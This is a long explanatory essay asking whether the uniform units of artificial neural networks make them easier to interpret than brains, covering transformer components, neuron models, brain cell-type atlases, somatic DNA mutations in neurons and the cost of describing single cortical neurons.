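# Does having uniform units make artificial networks easier to interpret than brains?

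## What are the units of a network and of a brain, and what counts as interpreting them?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small computing elements, called artificial neurons after the nerve cells of the brain. A training procedure adjusts the connections between them until the network performs some task, such as recognising images or continuing a text. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained network's behaviour by the computations its internal parts carry out, much as neuroscientists have long tried to do for brains.

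The artificial neurons in a network mostly follow one simple rule and differ only in numbers learned in training. A brain's neurons come in many types, and even their DNA differs a little from cell to cell. Whether this makes the artificial network easier to explain depends on what the parts are, in what sense they are alike, and what counts as an explanation. Here, a *unit* is the smallest repeated computing element under discussion, such as an artificial neuron, a nerve cell or a transistor. *Unit uniformity* means that all units follow the same input-output rule and differ only in their connections and weights.

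### The artificial neuron

The idea dates from 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the nerve cell as a logic device that is either on or off. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces the idea from there to Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron, a machine that learned by adjusting the numerical weight of each connection.

A modern artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and puts the sum through a fixed nonlinear function f:

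y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, if a neuron has weights 1 and −2 and a bias of 0.5, inputs of 3 and 2 give 3 − 4 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the output is 0. If the second input is 1 instead, the sum is 1.5, and so is the output. A second neuron, with weights −1 and 2 and a bias of 0, outputs 1 and 0 for the same two pairs of inputs. The two neurons apply the same rule but do roughly opposite jobs, and they differ only in these three numbers, whereas each neuron in a large language model has thousands.

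### The parts of a transformer

The models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, and a transformer contains more than neurons. Text enters it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for every token the model maintains a long list of numbers, a vector, called the residual stream. Each layer adds something to that vector. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write one layer as

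h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

where h is the residual stream as it comes in. Since every step is an addition, the final vector equals the starting one plus the sum of all the contributions along the way, and a researcher can take the sum apart again and look at each contributor.

Attention moves information from one token to another. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies the stream by learned matrices to produce a "query", a "key" and a "value" for every token. It compares one token's query with the other tokens' keys, turns the matches into proportions that sum to one, mixes the values in those proportions and adds the result to the stream. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) give the example of the word "bat", whose vector may start with features of both sports and animals and lose the animal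 ones if "baseball" appeared earlier. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed that how a head selects tokens is separable from what information it moves from them.

The artificial neurons are in the other half of the layer, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. One matrix holds the input weights of all the neurons and produces a weighted sum for each neuron. A nonlinear function transforms each sum, and a second matrix converts the results into a vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. According to Elhage and colleagues, an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

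Many current models use a slightly more complex neuron. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested gated layers, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums instead of one, applies a nonlinear function to one of them and multiplies the results. In the version called SwiGLU, that function is Swish, which multiplies a number z by 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If the gating sum is 1.5 and the other sum is −2, Swish turns 1.5 into about 1.23 and the neuron outputs about −2.45. A ReLU neuron could not produce this value because its output is never negative. The extra sum requires a third weight matrix, so Shazeer cut the layer from 3,072 neurons to 2,048 to keep the comparison fair. The prediction error (log-perplexity, where lower is better) still fell from 1.677 to 1.636. Shazeer had no explanation for the gain and credited "divine benevolence". The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families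 all adopted SwiGLU (*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, 2026). In such models, researchers usually use "neuron" to mean one entry of the product, just before the last matrix, as in *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024).

It makes sense to treat an MLP's neurons as units because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron's sum separately. No comparable operation singles out individual entries of the residual stream. If we rotated the whole stream and adjusted every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, we would have the same model.

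### The biological neuron

A human brain has around 86 billion neurons, each receiving inputs from about 10,000 others on average, according to *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena*. The inputs arrive at synapses, junctions where one cell releases chemicals called neurotransmitters onto another. Excitatory inputs push the voltage across the receiving cell's membrane towards a threshold, and inhibitory inputs hold it down. When the voltage reaches the threshold, the cell fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs along its output fibre, the axon, to the next set of synapses.

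The standard simplified model of this is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

τ dV/dt = −V + R·I

V is the voltage above its resting level, I is the total incoming current, R is the resistance of the membrane, and τ is the time constant, which sets how fast the voltage leaks away. When V reaches the threshold, the model cell spikes, its voltage resets, and it cannot fire again for a short refractory period. *Neuronify*, a paper about a teaching simulator, describes these steps. The simulations in *Memories in a network with excitatory and inhibitory plasticity* use a τ of 20 milliseconds and an R of 80 megohms. With those values, a steady current of 0.25 nanoamperes would drive the voltage towards 20 millivolts. If the threshold were 15 millivolts, the cell would fire after about 28 milliseconds at that current, but a steady current of 0.18 nanoamperes would never make it fire.

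A biological neuron's synaptic strengths correspond to an artificial neuron's weights, its threshold loosely to the bias, and its number of spikes per second to the output. For example, maggots have a neuron with 130 inputs and 200 outputs that fires faster the further the body stretches, and a ReLU neuron would approximate this fairly well.

A ReLU neuron's output depends only on its present inputs, whereas a leaky brain neuron adds up inputs that arrive over tens of milliseconds. Two weak inputs that arrive close together can therefore have an effect on the brain neuron that they wouldn't have if they arrived further apart. A typical brain neuron releases either an excitatory transmitter or an inhibitory one, a regularity known as Dale's law, while an artificial neuron can excite some of its targets and inhibit others. Brains also have neuromodulators, slower and more widely spread chemicals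 that change how whole regions respond over seconds to minutes. The artificial neuron's formula has no term for them. The neurobiologist Mac Shine told Quanta Magazine, "You would have no idea where to put that in a neural network."

Even in the simplified model, cells can differ in more than their connections. *Functional connectivity drifts during sleep* simulates a network of excitatory and inhibitory cells that all obey the integrate-and-fire equation, but gives each group its own threshold, capacitance, leak and refractory period. To rebuild such a network, an experimenter would have to measure those constants as well as the wiring.

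### Three things "uniform" can mean

People who call artificial units uniform usually mean that the units all obey one equation, which is how unit uniformity is defined above. The neurons in an MLP layer are uniform in this sense. Brain neurons share the basic cycle of input, spike and release, but almost everything else about them varies, even between two cells of the same type.

A network can also use the same weights in many units, which engineers call weight tying. A convolutional network, the classic design for images, applies one small set of weights at every location in the picture. Similarly, a transformer applies the same MLP to every token of text. In Shazeer's baseline model, each layer has 3,072 neurons and the input is 512 tokens long, so a layer performs about 1.57 million neuron evaluations per input, but a researcher has only 3,072 different neurons to explain. Brains have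 no known way to copy one cell's synaptic strengths into another.

Units can also be interchangeable. Swapping two neurons in one MLP layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the output, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Mathematicians call such a change a symmetry. *Diffusion-Guided Renormalization of Neural Systems via Tensor Networks* (2025) likewise notes that neurons often have no canonical ordering.

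In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) doubt that brains can be understood the way gases are, by using quantities such as temperature and pressure to summarise the motion of countless atoms. Gas atoms are exchangeable and have short memories, while each brain cell may be unique, with a memory that reaches back to the animal's birth. A trained artificial neuron is much closer to a brain cell than to an atom in both respects. Its weights are a record of its training, and it can trade places with another neuron only if their weights move with them.

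Networks are only partly uniform. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a transformer block mixes neurons with attention heads, normalisation steps and several kinds of projection. A head differs from a neuron in that its output depends on other tokens and is a vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers before the last projection. Some models, such as DeepSeek-V3, also have many alternative MLPs (a "mixture of experts") and send each token through only a few of them. Neurons also differ by position, since one in an early layer cannot use what a later layer will compute. Units are therefore uniform only within one kind of component, and interchangeable only within one layer. Even so, a network has only a handful of kinds of component, while the human brain is usually credited with hundreds of neuron types.

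### What it would take to have interpreted a network

Knowing the rule that the units follow is not enough to understand a network. Lillicrap and Kording write that researchers can inspect anything in a trained network, including every weight and elementary operation, but that nobody they know feels they understand how it tells a cat from a dog.

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of understanding a system that processes information, which give one way to describe what is missing. The computational level is the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level is the procedure and internal representations it uses, and the implementational level is the physical parts that carry out the procedure. For a cash register, the problem is addition, the procedure is adding digits from the right and carrying, and the parts may be cogs or chips. The levels constrain each other only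 loosely. For example, *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) cites networks that learned to do modular arithmetic, the kind used on a clock face, using Fourier components, which are waves. That method would have been hard to guess from the task or from the formula for a neuron.

Unit uniformity is a fact about the implementational level, which is already well understood in language models. Keller and Eisenmann observe that people understand the hardware very well, that the software defines the matrix multiplications exactly, and that the designers chose the training objective themselves. The models' abilities still surprise them. Mechanistic interpretability mostly seeks the algorithm, which lies between the implementation and the objective. Elhage and colleagues compare this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source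 code. The results usually take the form of *features*, properties of the input that the network represents, and *circuits*, sets of units and connections that carry out an identifiable computation. Features need not correspond to individual units, since a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

Marr's levels describe kinds of understanding but don't specify when anyone has achieved it, so stricter tests are needed. The mildest is prediction. A good account of a network should let people predict what the network will do on inputs that nobody has tried. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017), which applied the methods of neuroscience to an old computer chip, discusses two harder tests. The first is repair, an idea taken from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, which holds that whoever understands a system can fix a broken one. The second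 is replacement, which requires describing a part's inputs, transformation and outputs accurately enough that an entirely synthetic component could take its place.

These tests work better for brains than for artificial networks, where full access makes them too easy to pass. Anyone with the weights can predict a network's output perfectly by running it, replace any part with a copy, and repair damage by restoring a backup, all without understanding the network. So an interpretation of an artificial network must also be short enough, or in familiar enough terms, for a person to use. Lillicrap and Kording make compactness central. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player can avoid ever losing by following three rules. No such list is known for Go, and when they wrote, engineers could not easily compress networks that classify everyday photographs below about 100,000 parameters.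 They propose a demanding standard for interpretation, which is a language of description good enough for people to write a capable network directly, without training it.

In practice, interpretability researchers often settle for finding a small set of attention heads and MLP layers that is enough to reproduce one behaviour, and they intervene on these parts to check that they cause it. Barez and colleagues caution that such an explanation may capture one causal pathway and miss others, and that even a correct explanation does not guarantee control over the behaviour.

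### Three possible answers

Uniform units might make a network easier to interpret, because a researcher who knows the rule for one artificial neuron knows it for all of them and can concentrate on the connections. Jonas and Kording list having a single type of transistor among the reasons the microprocessor they studied should be easier to analyse than a brain.

Uniform units might also make a network harder to interpret. Whittington and Dorrell argue that biological constraints, including the genetic differences between cell types, tie particular jobs to particular neurons, so that a recording from a single cell can reveal which algorithm is running. In a network of interchangeable units, there may be no reason for any one neuron to mean anything by itself.

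Or uniformity may matter little either way, because most of what needs explaining is not in the units. Lillicrap and Kording give the example of balloons. An adult knows that they are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. None of this follows from a rule for neurons, and any system that knows it has to store it, whatever the system is made of. On this view, the obstacle is how much a network has learned about a complicated world, and a researcher would face it whether the units were identical or came in a thousand types.

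## How different are a brain's neurons from one another?

A neuron in the eye and a neuron in the spinal cord carry almost exactly the same DNA. They differ because each uses a different selection of its genes, so it makes different channels, receptors and transmitters, grows into a different shape and forms different connections. A *cell type* is a group of neurons that resemble one another in some or all of these ways. DNA also varies slightly from cell to cell, which is called somatic mosaicism. Cell types have created a great deal of work for people who map circuits, while mosaicism has created almost none, as far as anyone can tell.

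### How researchers make a cell-type atlas

A cell that uses a gene copies it into RNA, so a cell's RNA shows which genes are active. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts those copies in each cell. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, used this method on the whole mouse brain. They sliced fresh brains, cut out each region separately, and broke the tissue into single cells with an enzyme and increasingly narrow pipettes. A machine then enclosed each cell in a droplet with its own chemical barcode, which tagged the cell's RNA so that the team could sequence thousands of cells together and still identify which RNA came from which cell. They collected about seven million cells from 317 mice, equal to roughly 5% of the cells in one mouse brain, and discarded over 40% of them, mostly because they were damaged or mixed with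 debris from other cells.

The remaining data form a table with a row for each cell and a column for each gene. A clustering program links each cell to the cells with the most similar rows, finds densely linked groups, and repeats the search within each group until no further split passes a fixed test. Yao and colleagues required at least eight genes to separate any two clusters. A gene counted only if at least 40 or 50% of the cells in one cluster (depending on the chemistry) used it, and at more than twice the level found in the other cluster. The share of cells using it in the other cluster also had to be less than 30% of the share in the first. For example, if 60% of the cells in one cluster used a gene, fewer than 18% in the other could.

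Pulling a brain apart destroys the information about where each cell was, so the team used MERFISH, which leaves the tissue in place, to recover it. Fluorescent probes attach to the RNA in a thin slice, and over repeated rounds of imaging each gene's RNA lights up in its own on-off pattern. The team read 500 genes this way in 59 slices of one mouse's brain and assigned each of about 4.3 million cells to the cluster it matched best. Every subclass of neuron had its own territory. The clustering program had no location data, so this is good evidence that the groups are real, although the team later used the maps to adjust borderline cases.

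Gene expression alone doesn't show how a cell behaves, so researchers use Patch-seq, which takes several measurements from the same cell. *A multimodal cell census and atlas of the mammalian primary motor cortex* describes its use on more than 1,300 neurons from the mouse motor cortex. Researchers attached a fine glass pipette to each neuron, injected steps of current, recorded its electrical response, filled the cell with a tracer that shows its shape, and sequenced its RNA. They recovered the shape of about half the neurons and matched the cells to 77 types that earlier sequencing had defined.

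Researchers use another method to map wiring. They image the tissue layer by layer with an electron microscope and trace each neuron through the images to build a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. They have done this for the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, but only for small pieces of a mouse brain. The images do not show which genes a cell uses, so researchers must then match the cell types found by wiring to those found by sequencing.

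### What the numbers count

Yao and colleagues sorted the mouse brain's cells into 34 classes, then divided these into 338 subclasses, 1,201 supertypes and finally 5,322 clusters. Neurons make up 5,205 of the clusters, and the others include supporting cells, blood-vessel cells and immune cells. The hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain have the most clusters, many of them only slightly different from one another. The cortex and its related structures take up 4 to 15 times as much space as the other major divisions but have only a moderate number of clusters, so the cortex is one of the less varied parts of the brain for its size. Sixty-two clusters are exceptions to Dale's law, because they have the genes to release both glutamate, which usually excites neurons, and GABA, which usually inhibits them.

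Researchers sequenced RNA from the nuclei of about 3.4 million human brain cells, taken from around 100 sites in three people who had died. They grouped the cells into 461 clusters and divided these into 3,313 subclusters, which they regard as less robust. Both figures again include cells that are not neurons. Most clusters of inhibitory neurons appeared in every sampled part of the cortex, while some excitatory clusters occurred mainly in one area, such as the visual cortex. The sample contained fewer than one in 25,000 of the brain's neurons and could easily have missed rare types, so the totals are not evidence that people have fewer cell types than mice.

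The fruit fly's count of neuron types is higher than the human one. Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, used shape and wiring to distinguish 8,453 types among 139,255 neurons. Among the types that the team could match between brains, 59% had a single neuron in each hemisphere, whereas a human subcluster covers at least 26 million neurons on average. Comparing the wiring of those 26 million might split them into thousands of types, but nobody has a connectome of a human brain.

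Two later studies of the fly show the difference in method more clearly. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) maps a male's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and identifies 11,691 types by shape and wiring. *A high-resolution atlas of the brain predicts lineage and birth order* (Allen, Neville and colleagues, 2025) instead uses gene expression, pooling RNA data on 329,466 neurons from the central brain, nearly ten times as many as one fly has there. The first round of clustering gave 246 groups, which mostly reflected the stem cells that the neurons came from. A second round, inside each group, gave 4,167 subtypes, so gene expression also yields thousands of types in the fly when sampling is this dense.

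| Nervous system | Basis of the types | Finest groups | Neurons per group, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse brain | Gene expression | 5,322 clusters (5,205 of neurons) | About 20,000 |
| Human brain | Gene expression | 3,313 subclusters | At least 26 million |
| Fly brain (female) | Shape and wiring | 8,453 types | About 16 |
| Fly brain and nerve cord (male) | Shape and wiring | 11,691 types | About 14 |
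| Fly central brain | Gene expression | 4,167 subtypes | About 8 |

### Why the numbers keep changing

The mouse count has already risen from 5,322 clusters to 6,721. The Allen Institute's *whole mouse brain consensus* (2025) merged the original list with a separate Broad Institute classification of 5,030 clusters, which overlapped with it heavily but not completely. The merged version also has 43 classes, 414 subclasses and 1,386 supertypes. The two institutes had disagreed even about the larger groups, with the Broad Institute dividing the mouse brain into 16 classes and the Allen Institute into 34.

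Smaller datasets have yielded fewer clusters. The Allen Institute's study of ageing mice sorted about 1.2 million cells from across the brain into 847 clusters. *A global view of aging and Alzheimer's pathogenesis-associated cell population dynamics* reports 359 subclusters for the mouse brain, using a method that counts parts of genes as well as whole genes.

The clusters also depend on the threshold, which is how much gene expression must differ for cells to be separated. Yao and colleagues noticed that some of their clusters in the hindbrain, and among the supporting cells called astrocytes, combined cells that looked different on the spatial maps. They lowered the threshold to about half its usual value for those cells and reran the program, which produced finer clusters with more distinct locations. The original threshold was evidently too strict for those cells, and it may not have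 been right elsewhere. When the team hid some cells' labels and reassigned them, the typical accuracy was 98% for subclasses but 87% for clusters. They acknowledge that some clusters may not be true types.

A cell's RNA reflects what the cell is doing as well as what type it is, so a temporary change in activity could be mistaken for a difference in type. To check whether time of day had this effect, the team collected about 1.1 million of their cells during the dark half of the mice's day. Genes that follow the daily clock did change their activity, but cells from the dark half mixed with the others in all but one very small subclass, and no cluster consisted only of dark-phase cells, so time of day had not produced false types.

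Cell types can be tested more strictly in the fly, because researchers can look for the same types in a second animal. An earlier connectome, the hemibrain, covered about half of one female's central brain and included 5,235 cell types based on shape. Schlegel and colleagues treated each type as a prediction and searched for it in their own fly. They found 56% of the types without ambiguity, and another 13% after merging or splitting some. They could not find the remaining 32%, even though they estimated that 99% of the hemibrain's individual neurons had a close lookalike in the new brain. This suggests that many of the boundaries experts had drawn between neurons in the first animal did not hold in the second.

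The team responded by redefining a type as a group of neurons that each resemble a matching group in another brain more closely than they resemble any other neuron in their own. The hemibrain type AOTU063, for example, has six neurons per hemisphere that look alike, but their connections fall into the same two sets in all three hemispheres the team compared, so the new definition splits AOTU063 into two types. A difference that appeared in only one animal would not justify a split. Types defined this way seem to last. Berg and colleagues revised about 4% of the female fly's neurons when they matched them to the male, whereas the previous comparison had changed over 44% of the hemibrain's types.

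### Are the types separate, or do they shade into one another?

Counting types of neuron makes sense only if there are gaps between them. Weis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem in *An unsupervised map of excitatory neuron dendritic morphology* with a made-up population of two kinds of cell, which average −1 and +1 on some measurement. If each kind varies little, a graph of all the cells has two humps, and the kinds are easy to tell apart. As the variation grows, the humps merge. If the two kinds are equally common and have bell-shaped distributions, only one hump remains once the standard deviation of each kind reaches 1. Two kinds may still exist at that point, but no clustering program will find them reliably.

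Weis and colleagues then tested which of these situations applies to real neurons. They took 32,571 excitatory neurons from a block of mouse visual cortex about a millimetre across and trained a neural network to summarise each cell's dendrites, the branches that receive its inputs, in 32 numbers. For comparison, they generated artificial cells from 20 known groups with varying amounts of overlap. They clustered each dataset many times and measured how well the results agreed, where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. Agreement was at least 0.85 for well-separated groups. It was 0.63 for the real neurons, almost the same as for artificial groups with heavy overlap (0.62), and no particular number of clusters stood out. Apart from some exceptions in the deeper layers, most clearly the large layer 5 cells that send their axons out of the cortex, the shapes formed a continuum.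 They varied mainly with the depth of the cell body and the total lengths of the upper and lower dendrites.

Gene expression and electrical behaviour show a similar pattern. In the Patch-seq data described in *Phenotypic variation of transcriptomic cell types in mouse motor cortex*, neurons fall into broad families that hardly overlap in shape or electrical behaviour, but neighbouring types within a family often have no clear boundary. *Spatial profiling of the interplay between cell type- and vision-dependent transcriptomic programs* reports that in layers 2 and 3 of the mouse visual cortex, gene expression changes gradually with depth, and each supposed type occupies a stretch of the gradient. Allen and colleagues found both patterns in the fly, where neurons born early in development tend to form compact groups, while those born later form a continuum.

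Sorting neurons into types by what they respond to would be most useful, but the evidence for such types is the weakest. According to *Learning to cluster neuronal function*, discrete functional types are well established in the retina, but several attempts to find them in the mouse visual cortex have produced no well-separated clusters.

Neurons that overlap on one measurement may still belong to discrete types, because they can separate on another. Weis and colleagues looked only at dendrites, and some layer 6 neurons that were indistinguishable by that measure send their axons to different parts of the brain. Evolutionary evidence also makes it hard to believe that all the boundaries between types are arbitrary. The Allen Institute's *10x Whole mouse brain taxonomy (CCN20230722)* describes a related project on the basal ganglia, which are involved in movement and motivation. That project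 found about 60 cell types that have persisted through 80 million years of evolution.

The upper levels of the atlases look well supported, though the lowest level seems partly conventional. The mouse brain has a few hundred distinguishable kinds of neuron, and probably more, but the figure of 5,322 depends on where the team chose to draw the boundaries between types. Neurons that vary continuously still differ from one another, and a researcher has to measure where a cell lies on the continuum instead of looking up its properties by type.

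### Differences in the DNA itself

A dividing cell copies about six billion letters of DNA and makes a few mistakes. Chemical damage also occurs to DNA in cells that no longer divide, including nearly all neurons after birth, and the cells sometimes repair it incorrectly. So each neuron has a slightly different genome from its neighbour's.

These differences are hard to measure because a neuron has only two copies of most of its DNA, one from each parent, which is too little for ordinary sequencing. Researchers isolate the nuclei of single neurons from tissue donated after death, copy the DNA many times, sequence it and compare it with DNA from elsewhere in the same person's body. A DNA letter that has changed only in the neuron is a candidate mutation. The main weakness of this method is that a copying error in an early round looks much like a real mutation.

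Copying errors inflated early counts of mutations in neurons. *Somatic mutation in single human neurons tracks developmental and transcriptional history* (Lodato, Woodworth, Lee and colleagues, 2015) reported about 1,500 single-letter changes per neuron. *Single-cell genome sequencing of human neurons identifies somatic point mutation and indel enrichment in regulatory elements* (Luquette, Miller, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) applied a more accurate copying method to 52 neurons and showed that older methods had introduced false mutations. It estimated that each neuron gains about 16 single-letter changes per year, plus at least three small insertions or deletions. *Somatic mutation landscapes at single-molecule resolution* (Abascal, Harvey, Mitchell and colleagues, 2021) found about 17 single-letter changes per year using a different method, which counted a change only if it appeared on both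 strands of the same DNA molecule.

A neuron that gains 16 single-letter changes a year will have about 1,280 after 80 years, or one for every five million letters. If they fell at random, between 13 and 26 of them would be in the 1 to 2% of the genome that codes for proteins. Some of those would be in genes that neurons never use, and the copy from the other parent would usually still work. The small insertions and deletions may matter more than you would expect from their number, because Luquette and colleagues found them more often than expected in the stretches that control when genes are active.

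Larger changes are rarer, and their frequency is less certain. McConnell, Lindberg, Brennand and colleagues (2013), in *Mosaic copy number variation in human neurons*, examined 110 neurons from the frontal cortex and found that 13% to 41% had gained or lost at least one piece of DNA roughly a million or more letters long. Unlike single-letter changes, these seem to become less common with age. Chronister, Burbulis, Wierman and colleagues (2019), in *Neurons with complex karyotypes are rare in aged human neocortex*, found fewer affected neurons in older people, possibly because such neurons tend to die.

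Mobile elements are DNA sequences that can copy themselves into new places in the genome, and estimates of how often they do so in neurons have differed more than twentyfold. *Single-neuron sequencing analysis of L1 retrotransposition and somatic mutation in the human brain* (Evrony, Cai, Lee and colleagues, 2012) found fewer than 0.6 new insertions per neuron. *Ubiquitous L1 mosaicism in hippocampal neurons* (Upton, Gerhardt, Jesuadian and colleagues, 2015) reported almost 14. Evrony and colleagues later reanalysed the 2015 data and attributed most of the insertions to errors in the method, so the lower figure is safer.

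A mutation is most likely to have a visible effect when it arises early in development, in a cell that goes on to produce many neurons. The clearest cases are brain malformations that cause epilepsy, such as hemimegalencephaly, in which one half of the brain overgrows, and focal cortical dysplasia type II, in which a patch of cortex has disordered layers and oversized neurons. *Brain somatic mutations in MTOR cause focal cortical dysplasia type II leading to intractable epilepsy* (Lim, Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2015) reported mutations in the growth-controlling gene MTOR in the affected tissue of 12 out of 77 patients. As few as about 1% of the gene copies in a sample carried the mutation. When the team introduced such mutations into the developing brains of mice, the mice had seizures and enlarged neurons, and a drug that blocks the gene's product relieved both, which is strong evidence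 that the mutations cause the disorder.

Elsewhere the evidence is much weaker. Neurons from people with Alzheimer's disease contain more mutations than usual, but the disease may be causing them. Researchers also suspect that mutations play a role in some cases of autism and schizophrenia. Some have proposed that ordinary mosaicism gives healthy brains a useful variety of neurons, but no experiment has shown this, and one cloning experiment suggests otherwise. *The complete genome sequences, unique mutational spectra, and developmental potency of adult neurons revealed by cloning* (Hazen, Faust, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2016) found around 100 mutations in each mouse neuron examined, yet some of these neurons' genomes could still produce a healthy, fertile mouse.

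The fly results matter most for circuit mapping. Although each fly has its own mutations, neurons in different flies are similar enough that Schlegel and colleagues could find a match for nearly all of them. The two halves of the central brain differed by only 27 neurons out of more than 32,000. Nobody sequenced the DNA of the mapped cells, so mutations may explain a few of the remaining differences. If so, they have not stopped anyone from tracing a circuit. Deciding where one cell type ends and the next begins has caused more trouble. It invalidated a third of the cell types listed for the hemibrain and forced researchers to redefine cell type. Human tissue from epilepsy surgery needs more care, since a patch that carries an MTOR mutation may be wired abnormally. In healthy tissue, mosaicism has mostly helped researchers. Neurons that share a mutation usually inherited it from the same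 ancestor cell, so Lodato and colleagues could use shared mutations to work out which neurons in a human brain were related.

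## What does it save a researcher to have identical units?

A researcher studying an artificial network doesn't have to find out what each unit does with its inputs, because the network's designers chose the rule and wrote it down. Mapping a brain requires finding this out for each neuron, or at least each type of neuron. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a network's architecture to a machine that runs the program stored in its parameters. One short description is enough to explain how that machine works, while a brain would need a separate description for each type of cell, and perhaps for each cell.

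### Counting the unknowns

A toy network of 100 ReLU neurons with ten inputs each is stored as 1,000 weights and 100 biases. Those 1,100 numbers and the ReLU formula determine the output for every possible input, so a researcher doesn't need to measure anything else.

An experimenter with a complete connectome of 100 biological neurons with the same wiring, including the number of synapses in each connection, would still have to find each cell's threshold, its time constant, whether it excites or inhibits its targets, how strong its synapses are, and how far its dendrites depart from simply adding up their inputs. At one number per property, that makes 500 unknowns. Even if each property could take only two values, 2⁵⁰⁰ different networks (about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰) would fit the same connectome. Real cells have even more unknowns, because the synapses of one cell can differ in strength. If they do,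 the 100 strength values become 1,000 and the total rises to 1,400.

If all 100 cells had the same five values, the experimenter would need to measure only one cell. If they fell into ten types with no variation within a type, 50 measurements would be enough, five per type, which is one reason to build cell-type atlases.

But a file listing all 500 values would also remove the unknowns, even if the cells differed. Uniformity helps a researcher by making the units' properties easier to learn. That would save a lot of work in a brain, where every measurement takes an experiment, but much less in an artificial network, where every number is already on disk.

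Researchers have had the connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans*, a map of its neural wiring, for decades. The worm has only 300 neurons, in 118 classes, yet Mi, Xu and colleagues (2022) observed in *Connectome-Constrained Latent Variable Models of Whole-Brain Neural Activity* that nobody had turned the connectome into a well-calibrated, predictive model. The connectome does not directly give the sign or strength of a synapse, and the dynamics of single neurons are mostly unknown. Their model gave each neuron a time constant and a resting voltage, which makes 600 constants before counting any synapses. They fitted these constants and the synaptic strengths to recordings of about 170 neurons in worms exposed to three chemicals.

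The model predicted the activity of neurons left out of the fitting significantly better than models that ignored the connectome. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, found that using the connectome this way is more likely to work when neurons are sparsely connected. But Mi and colleagues also had to choose the form of the rule. They tried one version in which a synapse's effect depended only on the sending cell and another in which it also depended on the receiving cell's voltage, and the second gave markedly better predictions. Researchers don't have to run that comparison on an artificial network.

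### What one cortical neuron costs to describe

The toy count allowed one number for a cell's dendrites, which is far too few for the large neurons of the cortex. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) asked how large an artificial network would have to be to imitate a detailed model of one such neuron, a layer 5 pyramidal cell from a rat. The model divides the dendrites into compartments, each with 12 ion channels, and running it requires a computer to solve thousands of nonlinear equations.

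An artificial network with a single hidden unit imitated a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses almost perfectly, and the network's learned weights revealed the neuron's time constant. Imitating the pyramidal cell took a network of seven layers with 128 channels each. That network scored 0.991 at predicting in which milliseconds the cell would fire, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers.

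Much of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which pass more or less current depending on the voltage around them, so a synapse that has them has a different effect when its neighbours are active. Once Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the model, one hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

The size of a model that imitates a neuron depends on what the model is made of, which complicates the claim, often drawn from this work, that a single neuron is a deep network. Beniaguev and colleagues called their figure an upper bound, and it has since fallen. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) built a model with about 20 internal memories that fade over time, as voltages and chemical concentrations do in a cell. It reached the same standard with about 53,000 parameters, compared with about ten million for the earlier network. A version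 that first added up the inputs from neighbouring synapses, roughly as a dendritic branch does, needed only about 8,000.

The modelled cell has 1,278 inputs, so a ReLU neuron with the same number would have 1,279 parameters. By the first estimate, describing the pyramidal cell takes as many parameters as nearly 8,000 of these artificial neurons have. The latest estimate lowers that to six neurons. Neither description is easy to interpret, since Spieler and colleagues did not design their individual parameters to represent anything in the cell.

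A biological neuron can also compute things that a ReLU neuron cannot. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes a modelled human cell whose upper dendrite produces a calcium spike when either of two input pathways is active, but not when both are. A ReLU neuron that stays silent without input can't do this, because if each input alone pushes its sum above zero, the two together push it higher.

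### How much of the detail an explanation needs

Researchers may know that a cell has many relevant properties and still be unable to measure them. *An in silico framework for dissecting the mechanistic origins* (Meulemeester, Bast and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of models based on the shapes of 12 layer 5 cells from rats. Each model has 35 adjustable parameters, mostly ion channel densities. The database holds 4.2 million different models, all of which reproduce the electrical responses that characterise this type of cell. An experimenter therefore cannot work out a particular cell's channel densities from those responses.

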